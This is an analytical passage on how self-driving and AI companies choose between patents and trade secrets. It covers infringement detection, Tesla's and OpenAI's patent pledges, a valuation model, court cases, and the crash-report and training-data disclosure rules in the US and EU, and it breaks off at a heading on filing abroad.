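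For a startup, patents can also help raise money. They show investors that the company owns its technology even if the engineers leave, and a lender can sell them if the company fails. In August 2025 Perrone Robotics transferred a family of self-driving patents to an affiliate, which offered them as security the same day, according to Mondaq's *Autonomous Vehicle Systems the Focus of Perrone Robotics Campaign*. That November Perrone sued Tesla over five patents, including one it had offered to sell to Tesla in 2017, according to the consultancy Ocean Tomo. Ocean Tomo advises investors to make intellectual property a main criterion when assessing self-driving companies, but it has an interest in saying so because it sells patent valuations.

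Royalties often depend on the cost of litigation as well as the value of the invention. Suppose a patent owner asks a carmaker that has sold 400,000 cars for $5 a car. That $2 million may be less than the cost of defending the suit through trial, so the carmaker may pay even if it expects to win. But paying could encourage other patent owners to sue. This is less of a problem with cellular technology, because carmakers can license most of the necessary patents through a single pool, as ip fray's *Intellectual Ventures sues Tesla over 12 patents in Western District of Texas* (2024) notes.

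### Detecting infringement

To win an infringement case, a patent owner must prove that the competitor's product or method includes every element of at least one patent claim. The owner can check a lidar by buying one, tracing its circuits and measuring its laser pulses, but it cannot inspect a training method that runs in a competitor's data centre. Barnes & Thornburg, a law firm commenting on *Desjardins*, warns that this problem may matter as much as the dispute over patent eligibility.

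Ex Parte summarises a suit over Tesla's Autopilot involving patents on training driving software with data from a fleet of cars and in simulation. Outsiders can often learn from research papers, conference talks and job advertisements that a company uses such techniques, but they rarely learn enough to match each step of a patent claim.

Applicants can make infringement easier to detect by claiming something that outsiders can observe. Suppose a company trains its braking model to allow for slippery roads. A claim to the training procedure would be hard to enforce, but the company could also claim a car that estimates the road's grip and brakes earlier when the grip is low. It could then buy a competitor's car and drive it towards the same obstacle on several surfaces. If the car brakes earlier on the slippery ones, that is some evidence of infringement, but not proof, because the car might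 be reacting to rain on its camera instead of estimating grip.

A claim that covers only the visible result could fail under *Recentive* and *GoTV*, so the claim should include at least some of the mechanism. It should also cover only steps that one company performs. If a claim combines training by the carmaker with driving by the customer, the patent owner must usually show that one of them directed or controlled the other to prove infringement.

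As in trade secret suits, a patent owner must file a plausible complaint before an American court will order the competitor to disclose evidence. In *Bot M8 v. Sony* (2021), which concerned the PlayStation 4, the Federal Circuit held that the owner does not have to prove its case in the complaint but must do more than repeat the words of the claim and assert that the product matches them. An owner who suspects a competitor of using a patented training method may have little more than that to put in a complaint.

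If the case proceeds, the owner's lawyers and outside experts can usually inspect the competitor's source code, often on a computer with no internet connection. They may also obtain experiment logs and internal messages, and question engineers under oath. This evidence can show which training method the competitor used and when. The court normally keeps the most sensitive material from the owner's engineers, so the owner cannot use the suit to learn the competitor's secrets.

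Disclosure cannot recover records that the competitor deleted before it had reason to expect a suit. It may also leave doubt about how a trained network works. For example, the loading-platform patent describes finding a destination by matching geometric shapes. Tesla's code could show that a neural network finds parking spaces without showing whether it has learned to do anything comparable to that matching.

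### Promises not to sue

In June 2014 Elon Musk announced that Tesla would not start patent suits against anyone who used its technology in good faith. Tesla's legal terms define good faith narrowly. A company loses its protection if it asserts any intellectual property right against Tesla, asserts a patent against anyone else over electric vehicles, challenges a Tesla patent or sells a knock-off of a Tesla product. It also loses protection if it helps someone else do these things or has a financial stake when someone else does. The pledge applies only to activity related to electric vehicles, so a developer of self-driving diesel trucks could not rely on it.

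Under these conditions, a large carmaker that relied on the pledge would have to stop enforcing its own electric-vehicle patents against the whole industry. A startup with no patents would give up much less.

Tesla describes the pledge as irrevocable and legally binding, and promises to transfer its patents only to buyers who make the same commitment. But the pledge's terms say that it is not a licence and does not waive damages for past infringement. A company that uses Tesla's patents for years and then falls out with Tesla could therefore face a claim for the earlier use as well. In 2023 Tesla brought patent claims against Cap-XX, an Australian maker of supercapacitors that had earlier sued a company Tesla then owned.

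In a much shorter promise published in October 2024, OpenAI said it would use its patents only defensively, as long as the other party does not threaten or bring a claim, help others to do so, or harm OpenAI or its users. The exception for harm is so broad that OpenAI could invoke it against a competitor that distils its models. OpenAI did not call the promise irrevocable or say that it would bind a later owner of the patents.

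If either company broke its promise and sued, the defendant would probably invoke equitable estoppel, a rule that can stop an owner from enforcing a patent after misleading someone into thinking it would not. The defendant would have to show that it relied on the promise and would suffer material harm if the owner could go back on it. A company that had never read the pledge could not show reliance. Tesla's detailed terms give a defendant more to rely on than OpenAI's statement does, but also give Tesla more grounds for arguing that the defendant broke the conditions.

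## How do firms choose between patenting and secrecy?

Companies tend to patent inventions that rivals can see in a finished product and keep their internal methods secret. The better choice depends mainly on how long the secret would last, how likely a patent is to hold up if challenged, and how fast the invention will become obsolete. Economists have found that firms patent less when trade secret law becomes stronger, but their estimates of the effect differ widely, and most of their data predate today's AI companies.

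### A simple model

The following model illustrates the trade-off with invented numbers. Suppose an invention earns a profit of π a year as long as nobody else can use it, and the company discounts future profits at a rate r. If the company keeps the invention secret, it faces a constant yearly risk λ that a rival will learn or rediscover it, after which the profit disappears. The secret's expected life is 1/λ years, and its value is

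π / (r + λ)

The risk of losing the secret therefore has the same effect as a higher discount rate.

A patent lasts T years. Suppose it holds up with probability q and the company earns nothing if it fails. Its value is

qπ(1 − e^(−rT)) / r

With r at 10% and T at 20 years, a patent certain to hold up would be worth about 8.6 years of profit. If q is 0.4, the patent is worth about 3.5 years of profit. A secret is worth the same when λ is about 0.19, which means an expected life of about 5.3 years. Secrecy is the better choice if the company expects the secret to last longer than that.

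If profit also decays at 30% a year because the technology keeps improving, the decay rate is added to r in both formulas. The patent is then worth only about one year of initial profit, because it earns almost nothing in its later years, and the threshold falls to about 1.7 years. A secret with an expected life of two years would therefore beat the patent, although it would lose if profits were steady.

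| Chance that the patent holds up | Secret's break-even life, steady profit | Secret's break-even life, profit decaying at 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.1 years | 0.6 years |
| 40% | 5.3 years | 1.7 years |
| 70% | 15.3 years | 5.8 years |

The hardest number to estimate is q, because it combines several risks. If the patent office has an 80% chance of granting the patent, the courts a 70% chance of upholding it and the owner a 70% chance of proving infringement, q is about 39%. For a training method that rivals use in private, the chance of proving infringement might be 10%, which would reduce q to below 6%.

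It is realistic to assume that trade secrets in machine learning lose value quickly, because a change in technology can remove most of a secret's value even if it never leaks. Brown (2026), in *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?*, discusses *CreateAI v. Bot Auto*, a Texas case about self-driving trucks. CreateAI accuses Bot Auto, which was founded by CreateAI's former chief executive, of taking its methods for categorising and labelling road data, among other things. Brown asks what such methods are still worth once developers move to a new kind of model that needs them less.

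### What the model leaves out

The model leaves out the costs of filing patents and guarding secrets, as well as the use of patents to deter lawsuits and attract investors. It also overstates how much a company loses when protection fails. A company whose patent fails may still be ahead of its rivals for a while, and even a doubtful patent can bring in settlements. A company whose secret is stolen may recover damages.

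Publication can even help the publishing company. *Disclosure, Patenting, and Trade Secrecy* (Boot and Vladimirov, 2024) argues that patent applications let rivals see what each is improving, so they can avoid competing directly. The paper studies the US law that made most applications public after 18 months. Companies more affected by the law later charged higher markups. Those with moderately attractive prospects for disruptive inventions patented less and relied more on secrecy, while those with weak or very strong prospects did the opposite. The paper measures secrecy by how often annual reports discussed trade secrets relative to patents, which is only a rough guide to what the companies kept secret. It is also unclear which group a leading AI developer would belong to.

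### How firms respond when the law changes

Researchers cannot count secrets directly, so several have studied what happened to patenting when trade secret law changed. In 1981, US states began adopting the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model law that strengthened protection in most of them. They adopted it at different times, so researchers can compare states.

*Secrecy and Patents* (Png, 2017) covers 793 listed companies from 1984 to 1999. Png scored how much the Uniform Trade Secrets Act had strengthened each state's trade secret law, then averaged the scores for the states where each company did research. An average-sized increase in protection was associated with 38.6% fewer patent applications a year later. By the fifth year the difference had shrunk to 5.8% and was no longer statistically significant. Png suggests that companies quickly switch to secrecy for existing inventions, but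 that stronger protection also makes more products worth launching, and those products bring new patents.

The 38.6% figure depends on a statistical correction. Without it, the fall was only 6.9% and not statistically significant. Png made the correction because states might have adopted the act for reasons that also affected patenting. The correction used three unrelated uniform laws, including one that defines death, to isolate changes in trade secret law that had nothing to do with innovation.

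Png also found a fall of about 70% among companies whose states only weakly enforced non-compete agreements, and almost no fall among the others. This estimate is a poor guide to Silicon Valley, even though most non-competes are void in California, because the correction gives less weight to companies with research there. It does so because only one of the three unrelated laws took effect in California at around the same time as the trade secret act.

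In *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (2019, revised 2024), Ganglmair and Reimers examined 1.45 million US patents with priority dates from 1976 to 2008. They expected stronger trade secret law to affect process patents more than product patents, because rivals can usually see a product but not how a company made it. On a zero-to-one scale of legal strength, a full-point increase was associated with 11.9% fewer process patents and a statistically insignificant 1.4% fewer product patents. The Uniform Trade Secrets Act raised the average state's score by 0.42 points, so the typical fall in process patents was roughly 5%.

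Ganglmair and Reimers found that the shift away from process patents was concentrated in fields such as chemicals and pharmaceuticals, where companies tend to rely on either patents or secrecy. They found almost no shift in semiconductors, telecommunications and other fields where companies more often combine the two. AI systems have more in common with this second group, so the result may not apply well to AI, even though a training recipe is a process that rivals cannot see.

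Ganglmair and Reimers found small effects, closer to Png's uncorrected figure than to 38.6%. They did not use Png's correction, so their findings do not disprove the larger estimate. But that estimate depends so heavily on one correction that it needs more support before anyone applies it to AI companies.

Firms may also turn to secrecy when patent law gets weaker. From 2010, the US Supreme Court limited which inventions are eligible for patents, in decisions including *Alice*. *From Patents to Secrets* (Risch, 2022) compared patent suits before and after these decisions. Product and service companies with software patents became 50% more likely to include a trade secret claim in their patent suits. Other plaintiffs did not, so a general rise in trade secret litigation is unlikely to explain the change.

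Of these studies, Risch's is the closest parallel to AI, because *Recentive* has since made it harder to patent applied machine learning. But the study covers only companies that had patents and sued over them, so it would miss a company that stopped applying for patents. Lawyers may also have added secrecy claims as a precaution, even if engineers kept no more secrets than before.

### What companies report in surveys

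Levine and Sichelman's *Why Do Startups Use Trade Secrets?* (2018) analysed a 2008 survey of young US technology companies, about 12% of which responded. Software startups rated secrecy as more important than patents, but less important than being first to market. When asked why they had not patented a particular invention, 29% of software companies said that secrecy was adequate, and 25% that they did not want to disclose information. In biotechnology, medical devices and hardware, 45% to 59% of companies gave each reason.

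Levine and Sichelman attribute the difference partly to how easily people can reverse engineer software. This explanation applies less to an AI company that runs its model on its own servers, because customers receive the model's answers but not the program. The 2008 figures for software therefore probably understate how useful secrecy is to such a company.

The survey also suggests that companies use patents and secrecy together. On a scale from one to four, startups with no patents rated the importance of secrecy at 2.47 on average, compared with 3.33 for those with 100 to 200 patents. A company with more inventions may need more of both, so this difference does not prove that owning patents makes secrecy more valuable.

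Surveys of established companies also show heavy reliance on secrecy. According to Hall and colleagues, 45% of innovating UK firms rated secrecy as of medium or high importance between 1998 and 2006, while 26% gave patents that rating. Only about 4% of UK companies that did research and reported an innovation applied for a patent, though many of their innovations may not have been patentable. A 1986 survey by Mansfield, cited by Ganglmair and Reimers, suggests that companies with a choice kept only about one in three patentable inventions secret.

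### Evidence from AI companies

Recent evidence on AI companies is more direct but much less systematic. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026), Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside evaluators could publish because they worried that the findings could reveal trade secrets. This shows that both companies believe they have valuable secrets, but it doesn't show that they could have patented them.

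AI patenting is also growing. Global AI patent grants passed 100,000 for the first time, according to an annual count by the data company IFI CLAIMS (Esfandiari, 2026). Patent counts don't measure what share of inventions companies keep secret, and a company could be patenting more inventions while also keeping more secret. Grants also lag behind companies' decisions to patent, because patent offices have to examine each application first.

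### Why the choice is hard to reverse

A company can switch from secrecy to a patent only for a limited time, and it usually cannot switch back. Publication of the application ends the secret, even if the patent office later refuses the patent. An applicant can keep the secret by withdrawing the application before publication. An applicant that does not file abroad can also ask the US patent office not to publish the application unless it grants the patent, so the applicant learns whether it will get a patent before giving up the secret.

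A company that keeps a process secret can lose the right to patent it if it sells products made with the process more than a year before filing. Celanese used a secret process in Europe to make an artificial sweetener, which it sold in the United States. It later patented the process and asserted the patents against a competitor, Jinhe, before the US International Trade Commission. The Commission found the patent claims invalid because of those sales, and the Federal Circuit agreed in *Celanese International Corporation v. ITC* (2024).

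Celanese argued that Congress had changed the rule in 2011. The statute now bars a patent if the "claimed invention" was on sale, and Celanese had sold a sweetener, not the process it claimed. The court replied that Congress had kept the words "on sale", which judges had long applied to products of secret processes. The rule applied even though customers could learn nothing about the process from the sweetener. Without it, a company could profit from a secret for years and then obtain a full patent term as well. The court quoted Judge Learned Hand's 1946 opinion that an inventor "must content himself with either secrecy, or legal monopoly". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in April 2025 (Lovett, 2025, *U.S. Supreme Court denies petition regarding on-sale bar for secret processes*).

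According to the Federal Circuit, a company triggers the bar when it seeks payment from the public for carrying out the process. A robotaxi company probably does this when it charges for rides that use its secret planning method. It is less clear whether a developer does so by selling access to a model trained with a secret process, because customers receive the model's answers and not the model itself. The developer would still be unwise to rely on that difference.

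Even selling for less than a year before filing may carry some risk. The statute excuses certain "disclosures" by the inventor during that year, and Celanese argued that a secret sale discloses nothing. The court did not decide whether the grace period covers secret sales, because Celanese had sold its sweetener too early to benefit. A cautious company therefore files before its first sale. It can start with a provisional application, which secures a filing date for a year and is not examined or published by the patent office.

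Other countries treat secret processes differently, as Brooks Kushman's *On-Sale Bar Remains Unchanged Under AIA* (2025) notes. In Europe, selling a product does not bar a patent on the process used to make it unless the sale made the process available to the public. A company that has waited too long to file in the United States may therefore still be able to get a European patent.

### If a rival patents the secret

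A company that keeps a method secret also risks a rival independently inventing and patenting it. The company's earlier use will not usually invalidate the rival's patent, because the Federal Circuit treats someone else's sales differently from the inventor's own. The company would instead need the prior-user defence, which requires it to have used the method commercially at least a year before the rival filed or disclosed it.

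Suppose a developer begins training commercial models with a secret recipe in January 2026. The developer can use the prior-use defence if a rival files for a patent on the same recipe in March 2027, without having published it earlier, but not if the rival files in October 2026, nine months after the training began. This is a serious limitation in AI, because several developers often arrive at similar methods within months of each other.

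The use must also take place in the United States, which probably excludes a method used only in a data centre in Norway. A company that abandons a method and later returns to it cannot rely on its earlier use. The defence also generally fails if the rival's invention belonged to a university when the university's researchers made it. The last two limits could matter to AI developers, who change their methods often and compete with academic laboratories.

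A company whose defence succeeds can keep using its method, while the patent stays in force and still blocks the company's other competitors. To prove its case, the company needs dated code and training logs, and evidence that it used the method commercially. A company that doubts it could meet these conditions can publish the method instead, which stops others from patenting it later but also lets everyone use it.

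### A lidar component, a driving planner and a training recipe

The model can be applied to three parts of a self-driving car project: an optical component in the lidar, the planner that chooses the car's path and speed, and the recipe for training its driving model. The inputs below are assumptions, and all three cases use an r of 10% and a patent term of 20 years. The values are multiples of the invention's initial yearly profit.

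| | Lidar component | Driving planner | Training recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the patent holds up | 70% | 40% | 10% |
| Yearly decay of profit | 10% | 30% | 50% |
| Expected life of the secret | 1 year | 2 years | 1.5 years |
| Value of the patent | 3.4 | 1.0 | 0.2 |
| Value of the secret | 0.8 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

The lidar component is the clearest case for a patent. Rivals can buy the lidar and take it apart, so the secret will not last long once the product is on sale. The owner can inspect rivals' lidars for infringement in the same way. The company should file before it sells the component or shows it at a trade fair, especially if it wants patents abroad.

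The training recipe is the clearest case for secrecy, because rivals cannot see it and a patent owner could rarely prove that they were using it. With these inputs, secrecy would still be slightly better if the secret lasted only three months. The main threat to secrecy is that engineers who know the recipe will leave. Distillation would let a rival imitate the model without learning the recipe. The choice changes if the company plans to publish the research anyway, because applying for a patent first would then reveal nothing extra. Google applied for a patent on the transformer shortly before its researchers published the design in 2017.

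The choice between patenting the planner and keeping it secret is close enough that small changes in the assumptions reverse it. If encryption extended the secret's expected life to four years, secrecy would be worth about 1.5 times the initial yearly profit. If AI tools let rivals reconstruct the program within six months, secrecy would be worth about 0.4 times that profit, and a patent would be better. The company could also protect different parts of the planner in different ways. It could patent its method of braking according to the road's grip, because it could partly check whether a rival's car uses that method, and keep secret the software that weighs comfort against speed, which is harder for outsiders to infer.

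### Using both in one product

Png also models a product that combines many technologies, where a rival can compete only if it invents around every patent and reverse engineers every secret. Suppose a rival has a 40% chance of designing a lidar that avoids the patent and a 30% chance of discovering an equally good training recipe. If these chances are independent, the rival has a 12% chance of doing both. The real chance may be higher, because an engineer who changes jobs might help with both problems.

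In this model, a company should start by patenting the technologies for which a patent improves most on secrecy, and stop when the added protection is no longer worth the cost. A patent adds less when the rest of the product is already well protected. Suppose the company earns $100 million if it remains the only seller, and that patenting the planner instead of keeping it secret would reduce a rival's chance of matching it from 60% to 50%. If the rival could easily copy everything else, the patent would add $10 million to the company's expected profit. If the rival had only a 12% chance of overcoming the other protections, the patent would add $1.2 million.

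A company can also protect a single component with both a patent and a trade secret. It might patent a lidar's optics and keep secret a faster factory calibration procedure that it developed after filing, as long as a skilled reader can make the optics work without that procedure. Patent drafters should therefore know which details the company wants to keep secret, and someone should check research papers and sales presentations for those details before the company releases them.

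Data from a patented technology can remain valuable after the patent expires if the firm keeps it secret. Levine and Sichelman cite Google, which used data about users from its patented search algorithms to target advertising. Similarly, a carmaker could patent a sensor system and keep the recordings from its cars secret. When the patent expires, competitors can build the same sensors, but they still have to collect their own recordings.

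## When must a company reveal its secrets to regulators or the public?

A company must give a regulator information, even trade secrets, whenever a law, permit or investigation validly requires it. US agencies can usually withhold those trade secrets when a member of the public requests their records, but companies also claim confidentiality for information that mainly shows how well their products work. Some newer laws, including California's law on AI training data, require developers to publish information themselves.

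### Telling a regulator and telling the public

A company can disclose a trade secret to a regulator without losing it. If a robotaxi company gives a state agency its plan for stranded cars and marks it confidential, competitors still cannot read the plan, and the company has taken reasonable steps to protect it. But if the agency posts the plan online, anyone can use it.

A company that gives secrets to a federal agency risks their release, because anyone can request the agency's records under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA). States have similar laws. FOIA exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019), the Supreme Court held that commercial information is confidential at least when its owner actually keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. Under a 2016 amendment, to withhold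 the information, the agency must also reasonably foresee that releasing it would harm an interest the exemption protects.

To use the exemption, a company marks particular passages as confidential business information and explains why they qualify. If the agency rejects the claim, the company can sue to stop the release.

The federal trade secret statute makes a similar distinction for whistleblowers. An employee is immune from liability for disclosing a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity does not cover disclosing the secret to a journalist.

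### Waymo v. California DMV

Waymo sued the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) over documents the department already had. In early 2021 Waymo applied for a permit to deploy self-driving cars and marked parts of its application confidential. According to Sacramento County Superior Court's *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), the disputed material concerned how the cars carry out basic driving tasks and interact with support staff. Engadget's *Court rules that Waymo can keep its robotaxi emergency protocols a secret* adds that Waymo wanted to withhold its plans for handling emergencies, including how it analyses collisions.

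In October 2021 the DMV told Waymo that someone had requested the application under the state's public records law. Waymo supplied a redacted copy, and when the requester objected, it agreed to release some of what it had blacked out. The DMV said it would release everything unless a court stopped it. Waymo sued in January 2022, arguing that competitors would learn how it designs and operates its cars, as well as business processes it had developed over years.

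Judge Shelleyanne Chang granted a preliminary injunction that February. California's records law exempts from disclosure information that other laws protect, and the state's evidence code lets owners withhold trade secrets unless doing so would tend to conceal fraud or otherwise cause injustice. Chang saw no evidence of either and considered Waymo very likely to win.

But the DMV did not oppose the injunction and the requester never appeared in court, so Chang had only Waymo's account of why the redactions were necessary. Nobody had told her of any urgent need for the information. A requester might have argued that it is unjust to hide emergency plans from people who share the road with the cars. Gizmodo's *Court Lets Waymo Keep Its Secrets* suggested that the decision could influence how other self-driving companies handle their secrets. The decision is a weak precedent because it is an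 unopposed preliminary order from a trial court.

### Crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, decides in advance which parts of a crash report can be confidential. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires companies to report certain crashes on public roads if an automated driving system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. Companies must report the more serious crashes, such as those that kill someone, send someone to hospital or involve a pedestrian, within five days, and most others monthly. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day.

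Companies can claim confidentiality for only three fields: the version of the automated system, whether the car was within its operational design domain (the conditions in which its maker designed it to drive itself), and the narrative, a written account of what happened. To redact part of a narrative, a company must bracket the specific words and send NHTSA a separate letter justifying the claim. NHTSA gives no assurance of privacy for the other fields and cites *Argus Leader*, which makes it hard for a company to argue later that it expected privacy.

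Tesla completely redacted its crash narratives, while every other operator of automated driving systems, including Waymo and Zoox, gave detailed accounts, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. When The Washington Post sued NHTSA for more information about crashes involving Tesla's driving software, Tesla objected that competitors could use the data to judge how well each version worked, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*.

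Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026) reported in April that a federal judge had largely agreed with Tesla. The judge found that the narratives and the hardware and software versions were confidential because releasing them would cause competitive harm, but that NHTSA had not shown that releasing the data on operational design domains would cause such harm.

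In May 2026 Tesla nevertheless removed the redactions from all 17 of its robotaxi crash narratives. In six, another road user hit a stationary Tesla. In another six, the car was driving itself when it hit a chain, a trailer hitch, an electrical pole, a parked tow truck or, in two cases, a kerb. In two others, the system had stopped and a remote human operator then drove the car into a fence or a construction barricade. Without the narratives, readers could easily have blamed the software for these last two crashes. The redactions had hidden both weaknesses in Tesla's system and facts in the company's favour.

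Electrek (2026) reported in July that Tesla had disclosed a third crash under remote control, this time in a structured data field instead of the narrative. Companies cannot redact such a field under the 2025 order. But Tesla does not reveal how often remote operators take over, so nobody outside the company can calculate what share of takeovers end in a crash.

Some gaps in the data have causes other than secrecy. Senator Markey's office points out in a letter that Tesla's automated reporting system receives no data if a crash destroys the car's communications equipment, so it may miss some of the worst crashes.

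### Training data in California and Europe

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a high-level summary of their training data. The summary must cover twelve topics, including the datasets' sources and size, when the developer collected them, whether they contain personal or copyrighted material, and how the developer cleaned them. Developers do not have to provide a searchable list of individual works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The law has no express exemption for trade secrets.

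xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, in December 2025. Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its description of the law as a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime". xAI argues that the law takes its property without compensation, compels it to speak and is unconstitutionally vague.

The property claim has some basis in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), which concerned data that a pesticide maker had given the government. The Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that it can be a taking if the government discloses them after promising confidentiality. But Monsanto had no takings claim over data it submitted knowing that the government could disclose it. xAI can argue that it collected much of its data before California passed the law. California can reply that xAI chose to keep offering its Grok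 models there afterwards.

Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law in March 2026. According to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026), he criticised xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry. A company can describe its secrets to a court under seal, so xAI could have given the court details without publishing them.

xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. Bonta told the court that the law regulates only commercial speech, by requiring facts that help consumers choose between models, according to MLex's *California AG defends data disclosure law before US appellate court* (2026). The Center for AI and Digital Policy objects in CAIDP's *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* (2026) that xAI is claiming secrecy over material it obtained from others. That is only a partial answer, because a selection of public material can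 be a trade secret. The court heard xAI's appeal on 18 November and had not published a decision ten days later, so the law remains in force.

The strength of xAI's objection depends largely on how detailed the summaries have to be. A competitor would learn almost nothing from "Web pages collected from 2022 to 2025," but the exact rules for filtering those pages could save it months of experiments. The objection would be much stronger if California required the rules, but a high-level summary should not need to include them.

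The EU's AI Act requires AI companies to disclose some information publicly and other information only to regulators. Providers of general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, must publish a summary of their training content using a European Commission template. Under the template, larger companies list the top 10% of the domain names they scraped, ranked by amount of content. Providers must also prepare technical documentation on how they trained and tested the model, which they give to the authorities only on request. Article 78 requires officials to protect trade secrets, including source code, with exceptions for cases such as exposing wrongdoing in the public interest.

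These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the act's timetable, the Commission's power to fine providers of these models began in August 2026. AB 2013 has no confidential channel like the EU's, so California's officials do not see anything a developer leaves out of its public summary.

### Private agreements with evaluators

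Anthropic and OpenAI have created their own confidential channel by agreement. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, would have access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and less freedom to publish.

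OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

These evaluators may see more than a regulator would think to request. But they depend on the company for access, and readers cannot check whether a redaction protects a training method or hides an embarrassing result. It would help if an independent person could read the full report and overrule redactions.

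### The arguments for secrecy and disclosure

Secrecy can hide unfair decisions as well as dangerous defects. The law professor Sonia Katyal argues in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that people often cannot challenge discrimination by an algorithm because its owner keeps it secret. On Facebook, for example, women allegedly missed job openings because employers could show their ads only to men, and the women had no easy way of knowing about the ads they weren't shown. Katyal also objects that courts have denied criminal defendants access to the source code of programs that produced evidence against them.

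Publication also has drawbacks. If a developer spends $20 million finding a better way to filter training data and must then publish the method, competitors get it for free, and the developer has less reason to fund further research. Publishing details of a car's remote controls could also help someone attack the car.

The hardest cases involve information that is useful to competitors and the public for the same reason. Crash records for each software version would help a competitor judge Tesla's progress and help a passenger decide whether to ride in one of its cars. The case for publishing results is still much stronger than the case for publishing methods such as source code, because a competitor that learns that Tesla's cars hit trailer hitches can advertise that fact but does not learn how to build a better car.

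### Audits, summaries and delayed release

Fenwick's *Finding the Balance Between Protecting Trade Secrets and Public Safety Disclosures* proposes that regulators test self-driving cars themselves, so that companies do not have to publish how the cars work. Such tests could show whether a car brakes for a pedestrian or stops safely after a sensor fails, but they cannot measure the risk of rare accidents. If human driving causes about one death per 100 million miles, a self-driving car would have to cover about 300 million miles without a death before a tester could be 95% confident that its rate was no higher. Regulators would therefore still need the company's records from public roads.

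Fenwick, a law firm, also suggests letting companies leave confidential information out of their permit applications. This would prevent disputes like Waymo's, but the regulator would know less when deciding whether to allow the cars on the road. A confidential audit seems better for emergency plans and source code, as long as the auditor has enough expertise and can publish its conclusions without the company's consent.

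Summaries work best when readers can tell what is missing. SB 53, a California law on the most advanced AI models, lets large developers redact trade secrets from the safety documents they publish. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it. They must also keep the full version for five years, which lets an investigator compare the two.

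Delayed release suits methods that lose value quickly. If the profit from a training method decays continuously at 50% a year, about 22% of the initial yearly profit remains after three years, so publishing the method then would cost the developer much less than publishing it immediately. Companies may still resist even delayed release. In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2025), Tesla asked NHTSA to permanently protect information from a safety investigation. Delay works poorly for crash reports because people need to know about a defect while the cars are still on the road.

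### Would patents tell the public enough?

Patents would not give the public enough information to judge whether a car is safe. A patent must describe how to make the invention, but not how well the finished product works. For example, a patent on adjusting a car's braking to the road's grip would describe how the car estimates grip and when it brakes, without revealing how often the estimate is wrong on wet leaves, or even whether the cars on sale use the method.

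Patents also go out of date, because the owner does not have to update them when the software changes. The public would learn more from crash reports that identify the software version and from the number of miles each version has driven.

After a crash, investigators may learn from a company's patent which sensor readings and braking thresholds to request. The company cannot claim that anything it disclosed in the patent is confidential.

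## How are patents obtained and licensed across countries?

A company that wants to protect an invention in several countries needs a patent with effect in each of them. Treaties let it start with one application and postpone most of the cost for about two and a half years, but each patent office still makes its own decision. Licensing across countries is easier because one contract can cover patents in dozens of them. For patents on technical standards such as 5G, English and Chinese courts now set worldwide licence prices, even though most of the patents come from other countries.

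### From a US filing to patents abroad

Suppose a Californian company invents a braking controller that estimates the road's grip, and files a US application in March 2026. Under the 1883 Paris Convention, the company has 12 months to file in most other countries and claim priority from its US application. Foreign examiners then compare the invention with what was public in March 2026, so a rival's publication of the same idea that June does not count against the company. Priority covers only what the US application disclosed, so an improvement the company adds in January 2027 gets a later date. Europe has no general grace period like the American one, so a company that wants European patents should avoid publishing before its first filing.

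The company has until March 2027 to file either separately in each country or once under the Patent Cooperation Treaty, which has more than 150 member countries. The international application does not lead to an international patent. A patent office searches for earlier technology and gives a non-binding opinion on whether the invention seems new and non-obvious. The World Intellectual Property Organization publishes the application in September 2027, 18 months after the first filing. The official fees for a large US company are roughly $4,000.

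The company can use the opinion, and perhaps early sales figures, to decide where to continue. It has until September 2028, 30 months after the US filing, to enter the national stage in China or Japan, and until October 2028 in Germany or at the European Patent Office. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips, does not belong to the treaty, so the company must file there directly by March 2027.

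At the national stage, the company pays each office's fees, hires local attorneys and supplies translations. At 15 cents a word, translating a 12,000-word application costs $1,800 per language. Machine translation is cheaper, but one mistranslated term in a patent claim can narrow the patent, so an attorney still needs to check the translation.

The table gives approximate official fees for a large company whose patent has ten claims and is granted three years after filing. The US figures come from the January 2025 schedule, and the German and Japanese figures from schedules introduced in 2022. China has charged the same basic fees for many years.

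| Patent office | Filing and examination | Renewal for the full term |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $2,000, plus $1,290 on grant | $14,470 |
| Germany | €400 | €14,160 |
| China | 3,450 yuan | 79,600 yuan |
| Japan | ¥190,000 | ¥1.05 million |

Attorneys and translators usually cost far more than filing and examination. The US office charges renewal fees three times during a patent's life, while the other three offices charge every year and raise the fee as the patent ages. The first eight years of German renewals cost only €880, so a company whose technology becomes obsolete quickly can avoid most of the renewal fees by letting the patent lapse.

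The European Patent Office accepts applications in English and examines them for all its member countries at once. After grant, the owner can register the patent country by country or ask for a unitary patent, which covers 18 EU countries but not the United Kingdom. When the unitary system opened in 2023, renewing a unitary patent for its full term cost €35,555, about two and a half times as much as renewing a German patent.

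### Permission to file abroad

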